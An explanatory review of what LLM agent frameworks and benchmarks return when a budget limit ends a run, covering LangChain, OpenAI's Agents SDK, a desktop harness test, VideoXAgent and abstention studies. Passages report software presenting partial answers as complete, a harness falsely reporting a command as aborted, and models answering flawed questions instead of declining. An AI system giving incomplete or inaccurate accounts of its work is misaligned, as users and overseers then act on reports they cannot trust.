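In a loop that revises a text, every round produces a complete draft, so the software can stop the loop between any two rounds. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) examined whether the drafts also improve. One model call, the Writer, answered a question using several supplied passages. A second call, the Critic, commented on the answer, and the Writer revised it. Such loops usually end after a fixed number of rounds, which was six here.

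Shrivastava's alternative ends the loop when the meaning of the answer stops changing. A small program turns each draft into a list of 384 numbers, chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and calculates the distance between successive drafts. The loop stops once the distance has stayed below a threshold for two rounds in a row. It still has a maximum number of rounds in case that never happens.

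On 60 test questions, this rule used 38% fewer tokens than six full rounds. A model acting as judge gave both sets of answers almost the same average score, about 0.67 out of 1. A version that also used the judge after each round to check whether quality was still rising used 129% more tokens than six full rounds, because the judging used more tokens than stopping early saved.

The first draft scored 0.700 and used 86% fewer tokens than six rounds. Shrivastava concludes that revision slightly hurt quality, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). It is safer to conclude only that five rounds of revision brought no measurable improvement. Even that fits poorly with the usual assumption that an interrupted run returns a weaker version of the answer it would have reached.

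If the program could always pick the best draft, the average score would be 0.785, and the profile could never fall. None of the signals that Shrivastava tested while the loop was running could identify that draft. The figure probably overstates the possible gain, because the judge's scores are noisy and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be above their average even if all the drafts are equally good.

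One 8-billion-parameter model wrote, criticised and judged all the answers, and the questions had short answers that often needed only one draft. Shrivastava names both as limitations. The statistical test also couldn't rule out a small loss of quality from the 38% saving. A long report could have a quite different profile, because each round might add material. The method also needs a draft to compare in every round, but the supplier agent only opens pages until the end and produces no drafts along the way.

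### Runs that end before the first tool call

Agents with tools can end a run without leaving any partial result. In *ToolBottleneckBench*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested 21 combinations of model and settings on synthetic office tasks involving accounting, email, file and calendar records. They kept each task the same and changed one source of difficulty at a time, such as the number of tools described to the model. Every run had limits on total tokens, tool calls and turns. Each response also had a limit of 1,024 tokens, and reaching it ended the run.

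When the list of tools grew from 8 to 128, the success rate fell by 12.3 percentage points, and most of the loss came from runs that hit the cap. The cap had looked generous, because the median response in successful runs had 152 tokens and 99% had no more than 476. Of the 411 runs with the long list that hit the cap, 391 ended before the model made any tool call. In many of those, the model's hidden reasoning counted towards the cap and used all of it.

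Xu and colleagues then repeated the test with a cap of 16,384 tokens on the six combinations that had hit the old cap most often. The longer list lowered their scores by 43.7 points under the old cap but only 2.7 points under the new one. Models that rarely or never hit the cap barely changed, which makes it hard to attribute the difference to anything else. A few models have trouble with long lists for other reasons. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, lost 18.1 points although it almost never reached the cap.

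A limit in the wrong place can thus stop a sound run when there is no partial result to return. It can also mislead whoever investigates the failure. The grading software labelled 849 failures as choosing the wrong tools, but the model had made no tool call in any of them. The cap had cut off 838 of those runs.

Another part of the benchmark is close to a pure one-shot task. The agent has to follow a chain of records in which each record only points to the next, and the facts it needs are at the end. When the chain took 2, 6 or 14 calls, the agents succeeded 91%, 88% and 85% of the time. When it took 30 calls, none of the 80 runs succeeded, and 69 exceeded the budget of 128,000 tokens. No run got further than 23 calls.

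An agent stopped at call 23 has none of the facts, so a forced answer would be a guess. But it has a pointer to the next record, and a handoff note with that pointer would let a second run start at call 24 with a short history and a fresh budget. The benchmark gives no partial credit, so it scores the stopped run the same as one that never made a call. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues had an ordinary program follow the chain and left the rest to the model. Average token use fell from about 130,000 to 21,000, and nearly all the runs stayed within the budget.

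Of the failures, 91.5% ended at one of the benchmark's limits and only 5.5% with a wrong conclusion. It's unclear whether larger limits would have prevented most of these failures, because Xu and colleagues raised only the cap on single responses. The 91.5% also includes runs that the software stopped early because success had become impossible within the allowed number of calls.

### Which tasks leave something usable

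Searches and lists behave most like anytime algorithms. An agent stopped after pricing seven of ten suppliers has done seven-tenths of the work, each price is valid without the others, and the agent can keep the lowest. It only has to change its claim from "the cheapest supplier" to "the cheapest of the seven I checked". A search for a counterexample to a mathematical claim fits less well, because it may find nothing for a long time and then settle the question in one step. If it is stopped before then, a list of the cases already checked still saves the next run from repeating them.

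If an agent writes a one-page summary first and then expands each part, it has a complete but thin report from early on, and the draft is usable whenever the agent is stopped after that. If it writes from beginning to end instead, stopping it halfway leaves only the first half of the report, perhaps without the recommendation the reader wanted. Revising a finished draft is the least promising use of additional budget unless someone can tell which version is better.

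A proof is different, because nine correct steps out of ten don't prove the final claim. Some of the steps may be useful results, and a handoff note can pass them on, but the software can't return them as a weaker proof. In a migration, which moves a company's data from one database to another, quality can fall below where it started before it rises. If half the customers are in the new database and half are in the old one, a program that reads only one database will miss half the customers.

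Like an unfinished proof, an unfinished software patch may have little value, because the code may not compile until the last edit. SWE-agent, a coding agent that Yang, Jimenez and colleagues presented in 2024, nevertheless submits whatever edits exist when a run reaches its cost limit. This does no harm on a benchmark, where a broken patch scores no worse than no patch, but in a real project someone has to review it. SWE-agent's successful runs tended to be shorter and cheaper than its failed ones, but this alone doesn't show that stopping early is harmless, because easy problems take less work. Bai and colleagues partly avoided that difficulty in a newer study by comparing repeated runs on the same problem. They also found that additional spending improved accuracy little, but their runs all ended on their own rather than being cut off.

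Code has an advantage over proofs and essays because a program can often test it automatically. If the agent saves a version each time the code compiles and passes more tests than before, the software can return the last saved version at the limit instead of the current edits. The profile then rises in steps and never falls, as far as the tests measure quality. If only a single large change can fix a bug, the agent may have no improved version to save, and the best result available at the limit is then the original code with a note on what the agent tried.

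## What agent software returns when the limit is reached

An agent may have found seven good prices when its budget runs out, but they help the buyer only if the software returns them. The LangChain framework runs the agent loop in a component called AgentExecutor, which allows 15 iterations by default and has no time limit unless the developer sets one. What it returns at the limit depends on a setting. The default, "force", returns a fixed notice that the agent stopped. The alternative, "generate", makes one more model call to compose an answer.

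These details come from version 0.3. LangChain has since moved AgentExecutor to the langchain-classic package. The reference page LangChain's *early_stopping_method* still lists "force" as the default there, and a copy of the newer code in Supermodel Tools' *return_stopped_response()* contains the same two methods.

### One run through both methods

Suppose the supplier agent opens one page per iteration. It finds seven prices in the first seven iterations and uses the other eight on the eighth supplier's login page. If each iteration adds 2,000 tokens to the context and the agent rereads the whole context every time, it reads 240,000 tokens in total, about three quarters of them during the eight failed attempts.

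AgentExecutor keeps a list of every tool call and its result. After the fifteenth iteration it leaves the loop, and with "force" the caller receives this:

`{"output": "Agent stopped due to iteration limit or time limit."}`

By default, the seven prices are lost, because AgentExecutor returns its list of steps only if the developer has switched on return_intermediate_steps. With the option on, the caller also gets all fifteen steps, but as raw page text, so someone still has to extract the prices.

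With "generate", LangChain joins the fifteen steps into one text, adds the line "I now need to return a final answer based on the previous steps:" and sends it to the model. The caller might then receive this:

`{"output": "Supplier D is the cheapest, at $4.10 a bracket."}`

A careful model might state that it found only seven prices, since the login pages are in its history. But the line added to the prompt doesn't mention the limit or request a list of what is missing. The software also returns the answer in the same field as a finished one, with no stop reason, so a program that reads the field can't tell whether the answer is partial.

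The extra call uses about 32,000 input tokens, which adds 13% to the run's input. The iteration limit doesn't cover it, so a run with a limit of 15 can make 16 model calls. The call can also be larger than the developer expects, because it includes every step even when AgentExecutor is set to show the model only the most recent ones. On a long run, it could exceed the context window even though every earlier call fitted.

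### What else the caller might get

The model may respond to the final call with a request to open another page. LangChain returns the model's whole text as the output without opening the page, so the buyer's program would receive a request for a web page instead of a supplier. If LangChain can't parse the text, the run ends with an error.

"Generate" also works only with an older type of agent that LangChain has marked for removal. With newer types it raises an error, but AgentExecutor doesn't check for this combination during setup, so the error doesn't appear until a run reaches its limit. The caller then pays for all fifteen iterations and gets an error about an unsupported setting, without any of the prices.

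Agents that can request several tools at once return the fixed notice "Agent stopped due to max iterations." even if they ran out of time. The wording for some agents has also changed. LangChain's older tutorial *Max Iterations* shows this same notice for a kind of agent that now returns the longer one. A program that recognised stopped runs by matching the old text would have missed them after the change. A separate stop reason would have avoided this.

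How AgentExecutor enforces a time limit depends on how the developer starts the run. In the ordinary mode, it checks the clock only between steps, so it never interrupts a tool that hangs. In the asynchronous mode, which lets a program do other work while it waits, the time limit can interrupt a step partway through. AgentExecutor adds a step to its list only once the step is complete. If the interrupted step was placing an order, the order may have gone through without appearing in the list, and a final answer based on that list would omit the order.

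### An exception that carries the work

As of February 2026, OpenAI's *Running agents* guide describes a different default for the company's Agents SDK. When a run exceeds its turn limit, the SDK raises an exception called MaxTurnsExceeded, an error that also ends the calling program unless the developer has written code to handle it.

OpenAI defines a turn as one model call plus any tool calls it leads to, so a turn limit doesn't cap the number of tool calls. The model could open ten suppliers' pages in a single turn. The default limit in the JavaScript version is 10 turns, according to OpenAI's release notes. If it opened one page per turn, the supplier agent would reach that limit with seven prices and three failed attempts at the eighth.

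The exception may still contain the prices. OpenAI's SDK reference documentation lists a field called run_data, which can hold the original input, the model's responses and the other items the run has produced. A developer can extract the prices from this field or use them to start a new run, but someone who doesn't know about it may conclude that the work is lost. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer reported that some work appeared to be complete but that they couldn't retrieve the final output or the last tool result. Catching the exception and trying one more iteration produced the same exception.

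In November 2025, thomas-lab-openai (2025) proposed a way to resume after this exception for one final turn with the tools switched off, similar to LangChain's "generate". A member of the project doubted that it would help, because the resumed run might exceed the limit again. That is a real risk if the agent still has its tools, but without them the model can only respond with text, which normally ends the run. The proposal had gone stale by December.

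By February 2026 the SDK also let developers supply a function that returns a chosen output at the turn limit instead of raising the exception. OpenAI's example returns "I couldn't finish within the turn limit. Please narrow the request." The notice goes in the final answer field, much as it does with LangChain's "force". The developer can also keep the message out of the conversation history, so the model doesn't treat it as an earlier answer when the user asks a follow-up question.

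Such a function can cause trouble when another program expects data in a fixed format. According to OpenAI's release notes for version 0.15.0, the SDK checks the function's output against that format. If the format has fields for a supplier and a price but none for the status, a partial result has to look like a complete one to pass the check. A format for an agent with a limit should therefore include a status field from the start.

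OpenAI (2026) released version 0.26.0 of the SDK on 24 November, so some of these details may have changed.

### Five results at a limit

The table adds Anthropic's Agent SDK, described earlier, which is somewhere between these designs.

| Software and setting | Limit | Default | What the caller gets | Separate stop reason | Can the run resume? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangChain, "force" | Iterations or time | 15 iterations, no time limit | A fixed notice | No | No, a new call starts with an empty list of steps |
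| LangChain, "generate" | Iterations or time | 15 iterations, no time limit | A composed answer | No | No, a new call starts with an empty list of steps |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, exception | Turns | 10 in the JavaScript version | An exception, which can carry the work so far | Yes, the type of exception | Only if the developer builds a new run from the saved items |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, developer's function | Turns | 10 in the JavaScript version | Whatever output the developer chooses | Only if the developer includes one | Only if the developer builds a new run from the saved items |
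| Anthropic Agent SDK | Turns or dollars | The developer sets it | The cost so far and a session number, but no final text | Yes | Yes, with the session number |

Hou and colleagues also list limits in LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI. Knowing that a framework has a limit isn't enough to predict what a run will return when it reaches that limit, as LangChain's two methods show. A developer can find out by setting the limit to two steps and giving the agent a task that needs five. The test should use the same agent type and settings as the real product, because LangChain's "generate" works with one type of agent and fails with another.

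### Error or composed answer

The main argument for returning an error is that nobody can mistake it for an answer. If the buyer's purchasing program receives an exception, it has no supplier name to put on an order. If it receives the composed answer "Supplier D is the cheapest", nothing in that answer would stop it from placing the order, although one of the three unchecked suppliers could be cheaper.

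The main argument against returning an error is the cost of starting again. In the example, the seven prices are correct and the buyer has already paid for them. Writing an answer from them takes about 32,000 input tokens, while starting again takes up to 240,000.

If an agent reaches its limit, a second run may still finish the task, because costs vary so much between runs of the same task. But if a login page blocked the first run, it will block the second as well. The developer can't tell these cases apart from the error, which gives the limit but not the reason the agent reached it. Before version 0.15.0 of OpenAI's SDK, for example, a model that refused a request for structured data could cause the SDK to keep calling it until the run exceeded its turn limit. The developer then saw MaxTurnsExceeded, although raising the limit would only have led to more refusals.

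When results go straight to another program, an exception is the safer default, provided that it contains the work done so far and the documentation makes this obvious. A person who asked for a comparison is usually helped more by a text that gives the seven prices and names the three missing suppliers. Software can also combine the two designs by returning a composed text in one field and a stop reason in another. "Generate" could do this with a small code change and a better final instruction, such as one asking the model to list what it checked and what it did not. A developer would have to test whether a model follows that instruction reliably.

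### Stops that left a command running

All of these designs assume that the agent has stopped when the software reports that it has. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, tested this assumption in Crewroom, a private desktop application that Joshi built. A harness is the software around the model that sends it requests, runs its tools and decides when to stop. Joshi wrote a 30-item checklist for harnesses and applied it to Crewroom. Eleven items held, 14 did not, and 5 were not tested.

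Several promises about stopping held:

- At its step limit, which is about 100 steps, Crewroom named the limit as the reason for stopping.
- After a user pressed Ctrl-C to stop a run, it sent no further requests to the model.
- It refused to start a run with a spending cap on a model whose price it didn't know. Without a price, it would have had no way to enforce the cap.
- After Joshi killed the whole program in the middle of a command, the command ended with it. When the session resumed, the model received a message that the outcome was unknown and that it should check.

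The failures involved actions already under way. In each of three trials, Joshi pressed Ctrl-C four seconds into a 30-second command. Crewroom immediately reported that the command had been "aborted before completion", but the command finished its work. Crewroom exited about 30 seconds after the start, with the code that normally signals success. In another test, a command with a three-second timeout kept running after Crewroom had reported it as timed out, and the turn lasted 45 seconds. In 15 of 88 runs, Joshi also found tool processes still alive one second after the program exited.

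In these cases, stopping the agent limited model spending, but the software gave a false account of what the agent had done. If the command had been an order for brackets, the buyer would have both a report that the order was aborted and a confirmation from the supplier.

What the model learns afterwards matters if the run resumes. Joshi's design distinguishes 13 ways in which a tool call can end and sets out a message to the model for each:

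| How the call ended | What the model is to learn |
| --- | --- |
| A limit on calls, time or spending blocked it | It did not run, and the model should wrap up with what it has |
| The run hit its spending cap before the call started | It did not run, with a sentence specific to that cause |
| The user stopped the run before the call started, or the tool aborted | One fixed sentence that it was interrupted |
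| The program crashed before saving a result | The outcome is unknown, and the model must check before repeating the call |

The first message is more informative than LangChain's final line because it makes clear that the requested work did not happen. With the third, the user sees "Didn't run" both when a call never started, and so changed nothing, and when a tool aborted after four seconds and may have changed something. If the tool was interrupted while placing an order, a model that relies on this message could place a second one.

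Joshi also found the opposite error. After a crash, Crewroom reports an unknown outcome even for a call that never started. This error only makes the model do an unnecessary check, so "unknown" is a safer message than "aborted" when the software can't establish whether an action took effect.

The tests have clear limits. Joshi built the software, wrote the checklist and scored the results alone, and the tests used prepared responses instead of a real model. Most scenarios ran only once, although the Ctrl-C and crash tests ran three times. Some of the 13 endings have no test of their own. Even so, the Ctrl-C result shows that a report of a stop can be false.

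Budget stops were also rare in about three weeks of Crewroom's logs, which contain 320 completed turns, 40 that the user stopped and 3 that reached the step limit. These counts are incomplete and cover only one user, but they suggest that the code for handling a limit may run so rarely in ordinary use that nobody notices its faults without testing it deliberately.

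## Forcing an answer at the limit in a video-question agent

LangChain's "generate" setting makes the model write an answer when its budget runs out. Whether that is better than returning an error depends mainly on how often the answer is right. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding*, tested the same idea in VideoXAgent, Baidu's agent for answering questions about long videos.

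A language model directs VideoXAgent without watching the video itself. The model receives a question and the location of the video file, and can call more than 60 tools. These transcribe speech, read subtitles and on-screen text, find objects, or pass selected frames to a separate vision model. The test questions are multiple choice, and the directing model ends its response with the letter of one option.

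### How useless results feed the loop

In one successful run, the agent had to find out what happened on the third day of training in a 37-minute video of riders. It located the right part of the video and read the subtitles, which suggested wind, a fall or a mechanical problem as explanations. It then inspected frames from that part and found the answer.

Suppose the agent had searched the wrong ten minutes instead. Every frame it inspected would have added an irrelevant description to the conversation, which the model uses to plan its next call. As irrelevant descriptions accumulate, the model plans worse and becomes more likely to request almost the same frames again. Yang and colleagues describe this cycle as a trap that ends with no answer and wastes the budget already used.

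The supplier agent's login page is just as unhelpful each time the agent opens it. In the video agent, however, repeated calls clutter the history, so the model may be less able to answer after 40 calls than after 20. An answer forced at the limit is based on that cluttered history.

VideoXAgent's prompt tells the model not to call the same tool more than five times in a row. This is only an instruction, and a model that alternates between two tools can follow it and still repeat itself without making progress.

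### A cap of 125 and three warnings

The agent has a hard limit of 125 "node executions". A node is a model step, a message requesting a tool, or the tool's execution, so an ordinary round uses three nodes and the limit allows about 42 tool calls. When too few nodes remain for another round, the software switches off the tools and the model has to respond with text.

Like any step limit, the cap only loosely limits tokens. With GLM-5.2 as the directing model, the context ranged from 17,700 to 189,900 tokens per run on one set of questions.

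The software also sends warnings at 65%, 80% and 90% of the cap (roughly 27, 33 and 37 tool calls). Each warning gives the remaining budget and instructs the model to stop redundant checks, settle conflicting evidence by majority vote and commit to an answer. Yang and colleagues start at 65% because most runs have finished by then, and those that haven't are almost always struggling.

Majority voting is a questionable way to end an investigation. If the vision model misreads a blurred scoreboard in three similar frames, the three misreadings will outvote one correct subtitle. In the video of the riders, three explanations with one mention each would have had no majority. The agent needed an additional check, which a warning discourages.

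### The 217 questions

Whether VideoXAgent loops depends heavily on the model that directs it. With Claude Opus 4.6, every run on the five benchmarks ended with an answer, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro, some runs never produced one. Yang and colleagues collected all 217 questions on which this happened into a stress set. The versions of the benchmarks they used have 4,842 questions in total, so if Gemini attempted all of them, it failed to answer about 4.5%.

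The more accurate model may stop less reliably. In a separate comparison of directing models on 150 questions, which didn't include Claude, Gemini had the highest accuracy at 80.7%, against about 75% for Kimi K2.6. An operator choosing between those two by accuracy would have picked Gemini, the one that loops.

Yang and colleagues switched to Kimi K2.6 for the budget tests, a model that had played no part in selecting the questions. Even without warnings, Kimi answered 185 of the 217, so most of these questions trapped Gemini but not Kimi. The results apply to questions with a raised risk of looping and can't show how much the controls would help on ordinary ones.

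### Four caps with almost the same accuracy

With the warnings on, Yang and colleagues tried four caps on the same questions. The numbers of right answers below follow from their percentages.

| Cap in nodes | Tool calls, about | Right answers of 217 | Accuracy | 95% interval | Mean tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75 | 25 | 91 | 41.9% | 35.5–48.4% | 37,500 |
| 100 | 33 | 93 | 42.9% | 36.4–49.3% | 37,800 |
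| 125 | 42 | 95 | 43.8% | 37.3–50.2% | 42,000 |
| 150 | 50 | 93 | 42.9% | 36.4–49.3% | 44,700 |

Every run at every cap returned an answer. Yang and colleagues chose a cap of 125 because accuracy peaks there. But the best and worst caps differ by only four questions, the intervals overlap almost entirely, and each question was run only once per cap. The data would support a cap of 75 about as well, and that cap used 11% fewer tokens.

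Raising the cap also delays the warnings, which come at fixed percentages of it. The first arrives after about 16 tool calls with a cap of 75, and after about 33 with a cap of 150. The flat curve may mean that the model found nothing useful in the additional calls, or that it gave much the same answer whenever a warning prompted it to finish.

Small search agents show both patterns. *HALT* (2026) compared full runs of a 3-billion-parameter agent, which averaged between five and six rounds, with runs cut off after three. The share of exactly right answers changed by at most 1.2 percentage points on three sets of questions. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were told their budget and searched a source that kept failing. They typically answered at their last allowed action, whether they had eight or sixteen, and the additional calls did not raise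 their success rate.

### What the warnings changed

The other test kept the cap at 125 and compared runs with and without warnings on the same 217 questions.

| Result | Without warnings | With warnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers | 76 | 95 |
| Wrong answers | 109 | 122 |
| No answer | 32 | 0 |
| Accuracy, with no answer scored as wrong | 35.0% | 43.8% |
| Mean tokens | 47,500 | 42,000 |

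The gain of 8.8 percentage points has a 95% interval from 2.3 to 15.2, so it is probably real but could be small. Tokens fell by about 12%. Yang and colleagues note elsewhere that they measure efficiency by the agent's largest context, not by all the tokens it processes, so the 12% is probably the reduction in the length of the history at the end of a run. The cost could have changed by a different percentage, because the model processes that history again at every step.

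Of the 32 runs without an answer, 3 ended in tool errors and 29 used up the budget. Those 29 are hard to explain because Yang and colleagues present the forced answer as a guarantee that every run returns something, and they describe this test as removing only the warnings. If the forced answer was still active, it failed in 29 of 217 runs. However, a single software component handles both controls, so switching off the warnings may also have switched off the forced answer, in which case the test measured the effect of removing both. Every run in the comparison of caps also had warnings, so the perfect record there doesn't show that a forced answer is enough by itself.

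### When a guess costs nothing

The benchmarks score a missing answer as wrong, so replacing it with a guess can only raise the score. The same was true of the math problems on which Sun and colleagues interrupted models and demanded an answer. VideoXAgent's prompt suits this scoring because it tells the model to eliminate wrong options and "pick the best remaining guess" when there is no clear evidence.

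Outside a benchmark, a wrong answer can be worse than none. Suppose a right answer is worth +1, no answer 0 and a wrong answer −c. If a forced answer is right with probability p, its expected value is

p − c(1 − p),

which is positive only if

p > c/(1 + c), or equivalently c < p/(1 − p).

The benchmark doesn't penalize wrong answers (c = 0), so forcing an answer helps at any accuracy above zero. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good (c = 1), forcing helps only when the answer is right more than half the time. At c = 4, it must be right more than 80% of the time. For p = 0.438, the break-even value of c is 0.438/0.562, or 0.78, and it ranges from about 0.6 to 1.0 across the 95% interval for accuracy. An agent this accurate shouldn't answer when a wrong answer does clearly more harm than a right one does good.

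Forcing an answer is easier to justify for the supplier agent. With seven of the ten prices, it has a 0.7 probability of having found the cheapest supplier, so the break-even c is 2.33. If a right recommendation saves the buyer $300, forcing a recommendation is worthwhile as long as a wrong one costs less than $700.

This assumes that the alternative is worth nothing, but a handoff note with seven prices is worth something. If its value is v on the same scale, a forced answer is better only if

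p > (c + v)/(1 + c).

With c = 1 and v = 0.5, the forced answer would have to be right more than 75% of the time, so 70% is no longer enough. When the agent can return a useful note instead, a guess has to be right more often to be worth giving, even before counting how users react to wrong guesses.

### How good the forced answers were

The 43.8% covers the whole stress set, including the questions Kimi could answer without being forced. Yang and colleagues don't report how many answers came from the final call without tools, or how many of those were right.

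As a rough baseline, random guessing would be right 20% of the time on MINERVA, which has five options per question, 12.5% on Video-MME-v2, which has eight, and 25% on any benchmark with four. The overall 43.8% is well above all of these, but a model can often rule out an option from its wording alone. Measuring what the video evidence added would require asking the same model the same questions with no tools from the start.

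Without warnings, the agent left 32 questions unanswered and got 76 of the other 185 right. With warnings, it got 95 right across both groups. These totals allow a rough calculation of how many of the 32 it got right with warnings.

| Assumed accuracy on the 32 questions | Right among the 32 | Right among the other 185 | Change from 76 | Break-even c for the 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20%, a guess among five options | 6 | 89 | +13 | 0.25 |
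| 43.8%, the overall rate | 14 | 81 | +5 | 0.78 |
| 59.4%, the whole gain | 19 | 76 | 0 | 1.46 |

The last row is right only if the agent did better on questions where it had got stuck than on those it had finished unaided, where it scored 41.1%. That seems unlikely. The first row is right only if the agent gained 13 additional right answers on questions it could already answer, through luck or because a warning ended a confused run in time. The truth is probably between these rows. Forcing an answer could therefore be a bad policy when a wrong answer loses a third as much as a right one gains, or still a good policy when it loses slightly more.

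Even these 32 answers may not all have been strictly forced, since the model may have responded to a warning before the tools were switched off. Yang and colleagues could settle this by marking the answers from the final call in their logs and scoring them separately.

A user who sees only "Answer: B" can't tell whether it is a guess either. VideoXAgent's vision tools return the visible evidence, an answer and any uncertainty in separate fields, so the final answer could include that uncertainty.

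### Answering from the best branch

Another kind of agent can choose which line of work to base its forced answer on. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposed a budget-aware tree search for questions that require several web searches. The agent keeps several lines of investigation open as branches of a tree. The same model also acts as a critic, scoring each new step by how much it appears to have improved the chance of a correct answer, because models tend to be overconfident when they score their work as a whole.

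The search favours the best branch more strongly as the budget runs down. When a fraction r of the budget is left, the probability that the software picks a branch is proportional to V^(1/r), where V is the branch's value. If two branches have values of 0.6 and 0.3, the software picks the better one 67% of the time with the full budget. With a quarter of the budget left, the exponent is 4, so the weights are 16 to 1 and the software picks the better one 94% of the time.

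Normally a branch has to reach a value of 0.8 before the agent answers from it. If no branch has produced an answer when the tool calls run out or only 20% of the tokens remain, the software selects the unfinished branch with the highest value and instructs the model to answer from it without tools.

This should avoid part of VideoXAgent's problem. Each branch has its own history, so useless results from a failed line of search don't clutter the context from which the model answers. But the backstop lowers the standard of evidence. On the critic's scale, 0.3 to 0.4 means that key facts are missing and several answers remain plausible. If the best branch scores in that range, the model still has to answer from it, and the prompt gives it no option to decline.

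The software could base this decision on the value V that the critic already produces. If V were a reliable probability, the agent could answer only when V exceeded c/(1 + c) and otherwise return a handoff note. With c = 1, the threshold is 0.5, so the agent would answer from a branch valued at 0.6 but not from one at 0.4. Li and colleagues don't test whether V is reliable enough for this, and the overconfidence that led them to score individual steps is a reason to doubt it.

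With OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B and five tool calls, the search as a whole gave exactly the right answer to 33.8% of questions on average across four benchmarks. A majority vote over independent runs reached 33.4% with twenty calls. The questions are open-ended, so random guessing would score close to zero. Li and colleagues don't say how often the backstop was needed or how accurate its answers were. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a large enough budget makes the search very likely to reach an answer, but the proof doesn't cover whether the answer is correct.

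*Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same kind of search, adds a check on the final answer. The software compares the answer from the search with a revised version and uses the revision only when it looks safe, for example when it corrects a "yes" that should be a "no". Otherwise it keeps the original answer. Fang and colleagues call this "abstaining", but the user still receives an answer every time.

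### Letting the agent abstain

If the software doesn't force an answer at the limit, a run may end without one. In *HopRefusalBench*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 889 questions that have no valid answer, for example because they rest on a false premise. The right response was to decline, ask for the missing detail or point out the flaw. Each model could make up to eight searches. If a model used them all without giving a final response, the software did not ask for one. The table shows five of the ten models.

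| Model | Declined for the right reason | Answered anyway | Ran out of searches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.8% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.2% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16.2% | 26.1% | 54.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13.8% | 35.5% | 50.4% |

(The remaining runs declined for a vague or mistaken reason.)

Qwen3.6-27B gave far fewer false answers than GPT-5.4, but mainly because more than half its runs ended before it gave any answer. As Xie and colleagues point out, a lower rate of false answers can just mean that more runs exhausted their budgets. Forcing the model to answer might undo that advantage. When Qwen3.6-27B had no search tool and had to respond directly, it answered 47.2% of the questions as if they were valid and correctly declined 34.4%. These rates are only a rough guide to what it would do after eight searches, when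 it would have more evidence and a longer history.

The models' main difficulty was declining at all, since those that did gave the right reason between 85% and 98% of the time. The models weren't told they could decline, and Xie and colleagues had switched off their extended reasoning, so a prompt that explicitly offers the option could do better. Because every question was defective, the benchmark can't measure how often such a prompt would make a model decline a question it could have answered.

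Training can make a model abstain less often. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter model with a version that other researchers had trained to search by rewarding only correct answers. Both had instructions to respond "I don't know" if they couldn't solve a question. Of 80 questions, the original model answered 33 correctly and 32 incorrectly, and abstained on 15. The trained version answered 41 correctly and 36 incorrectly, and abstained on about 3.

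The trained model gave eight more right answers and four more wrong ones. By the break-even rule, that is an improvement in many settings, unless a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a right one does good. But users also get a warning on far fewer of the questions the model can't answer.

When Liu and colleagues gave a model half a point for saying "I don't know" on questions where none of its attempts was right, it learned to abstain on hard questions instead of working on them. Their method, BAPO, mostly withholds this reward until accuracy has stopped improving, and even then gives no reward for abstaining on questions where the model's attempts still produce many different answers. They report an average gain of 15.8 points on a score that combines overall accuracy with accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer.

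The model could make only three tool calls per question in both training and testing. It therefore answers "I don't know" both to questions it could never answer and to questions that need a fourth search. A user deciding whether to pay for a longer run needs to know which kind of question it is.

Software can also require an agent to answer at the limit, but reject the answer if it fails certain checks. In *Delivered, Not Used* (2026), a study of agents' memory, a model acting as judge investigates part of an agent's record within a fixed budget. At the limit, the judge has to answer without tools, using the evidence it has kept. The software then applies the same structure and coverage checks, and the same policy on uncertainty, as it does to any other answer. If the budget runs out without an acceptable answer, the software records an error.

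## Whether an agent can tell that it will not finish

If an agent recognised halfway through its budget that it wasn't going to finish, it could stop early, ask for a larger budget or write up what it had. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can recognise this.

### Asking the model at every turn

Lin and colleagues first let a model work on a task without a budget and recorded each turn and the tokens it used. They then showed the same model the record up to the end of each turn except the last, along with a budget and the number of tokens used so far. Each time, the model had to give a range for how many more tokens it needed to finish, or answer "impossible" if it could no longer finish within the budget. Because the questions came after the run, they didn't use up its tokens or change its course.

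If a run uses C tokens in total and Cₖ in its first k turns, the right answer to how many more it needs after turn k is R = C − Cₖ. Suppose a supplier search takes 100,000 tokens in all and the agent has used 40,000. The right answer is then 60,000. If the budget for the whole run were 80,000 tokens, the right answer would be "impossible", because the search needs more than that.

The study used four environments:

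- Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes two boxes onto targets on a small grid, with 2,500 tokens
- Search-R1, a set of questions that take several searches to answer, with 3,500 tokens
- SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair, with up to 160 turns
- Warehouse, a simulated electronics supplier built on real sales data, with limits on time, storage space and money

A Warehouse run has no natural point of success, since more cash is always better. Lin and colleagues therefore gave each recorded run a cash target and three limits, chosen so that half the runs met them.

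The models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Each completed 128 runs per environment, or 64 on SWE-bench. Extended reasoning was off or set to low, so the results may understate what the models can do with more reasoning.

Three scores measure the answers. The score for early failure detection combines precision P, the share of "impossible" answers that were right, with recall Q, the share of doomed checkpoints at which the model answered "impossible":

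F₁ = 2PQ/(P + Q).

Suppose the agent will not finish from 40 of the checkpoints, and a model raises 10 alarms, 8 of them correct. Its precision P is 8/10 = 0.8, its recall Q is 8/40 = 0.2, and its F₁ is 0.32. The feasibility score is the average of this F₁ and the F₁ calculated the same way for "feasible" answers.

The third score applies to runs that succeeded. If the model gives a range from L to H, it scores

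1 − (H − L)/R

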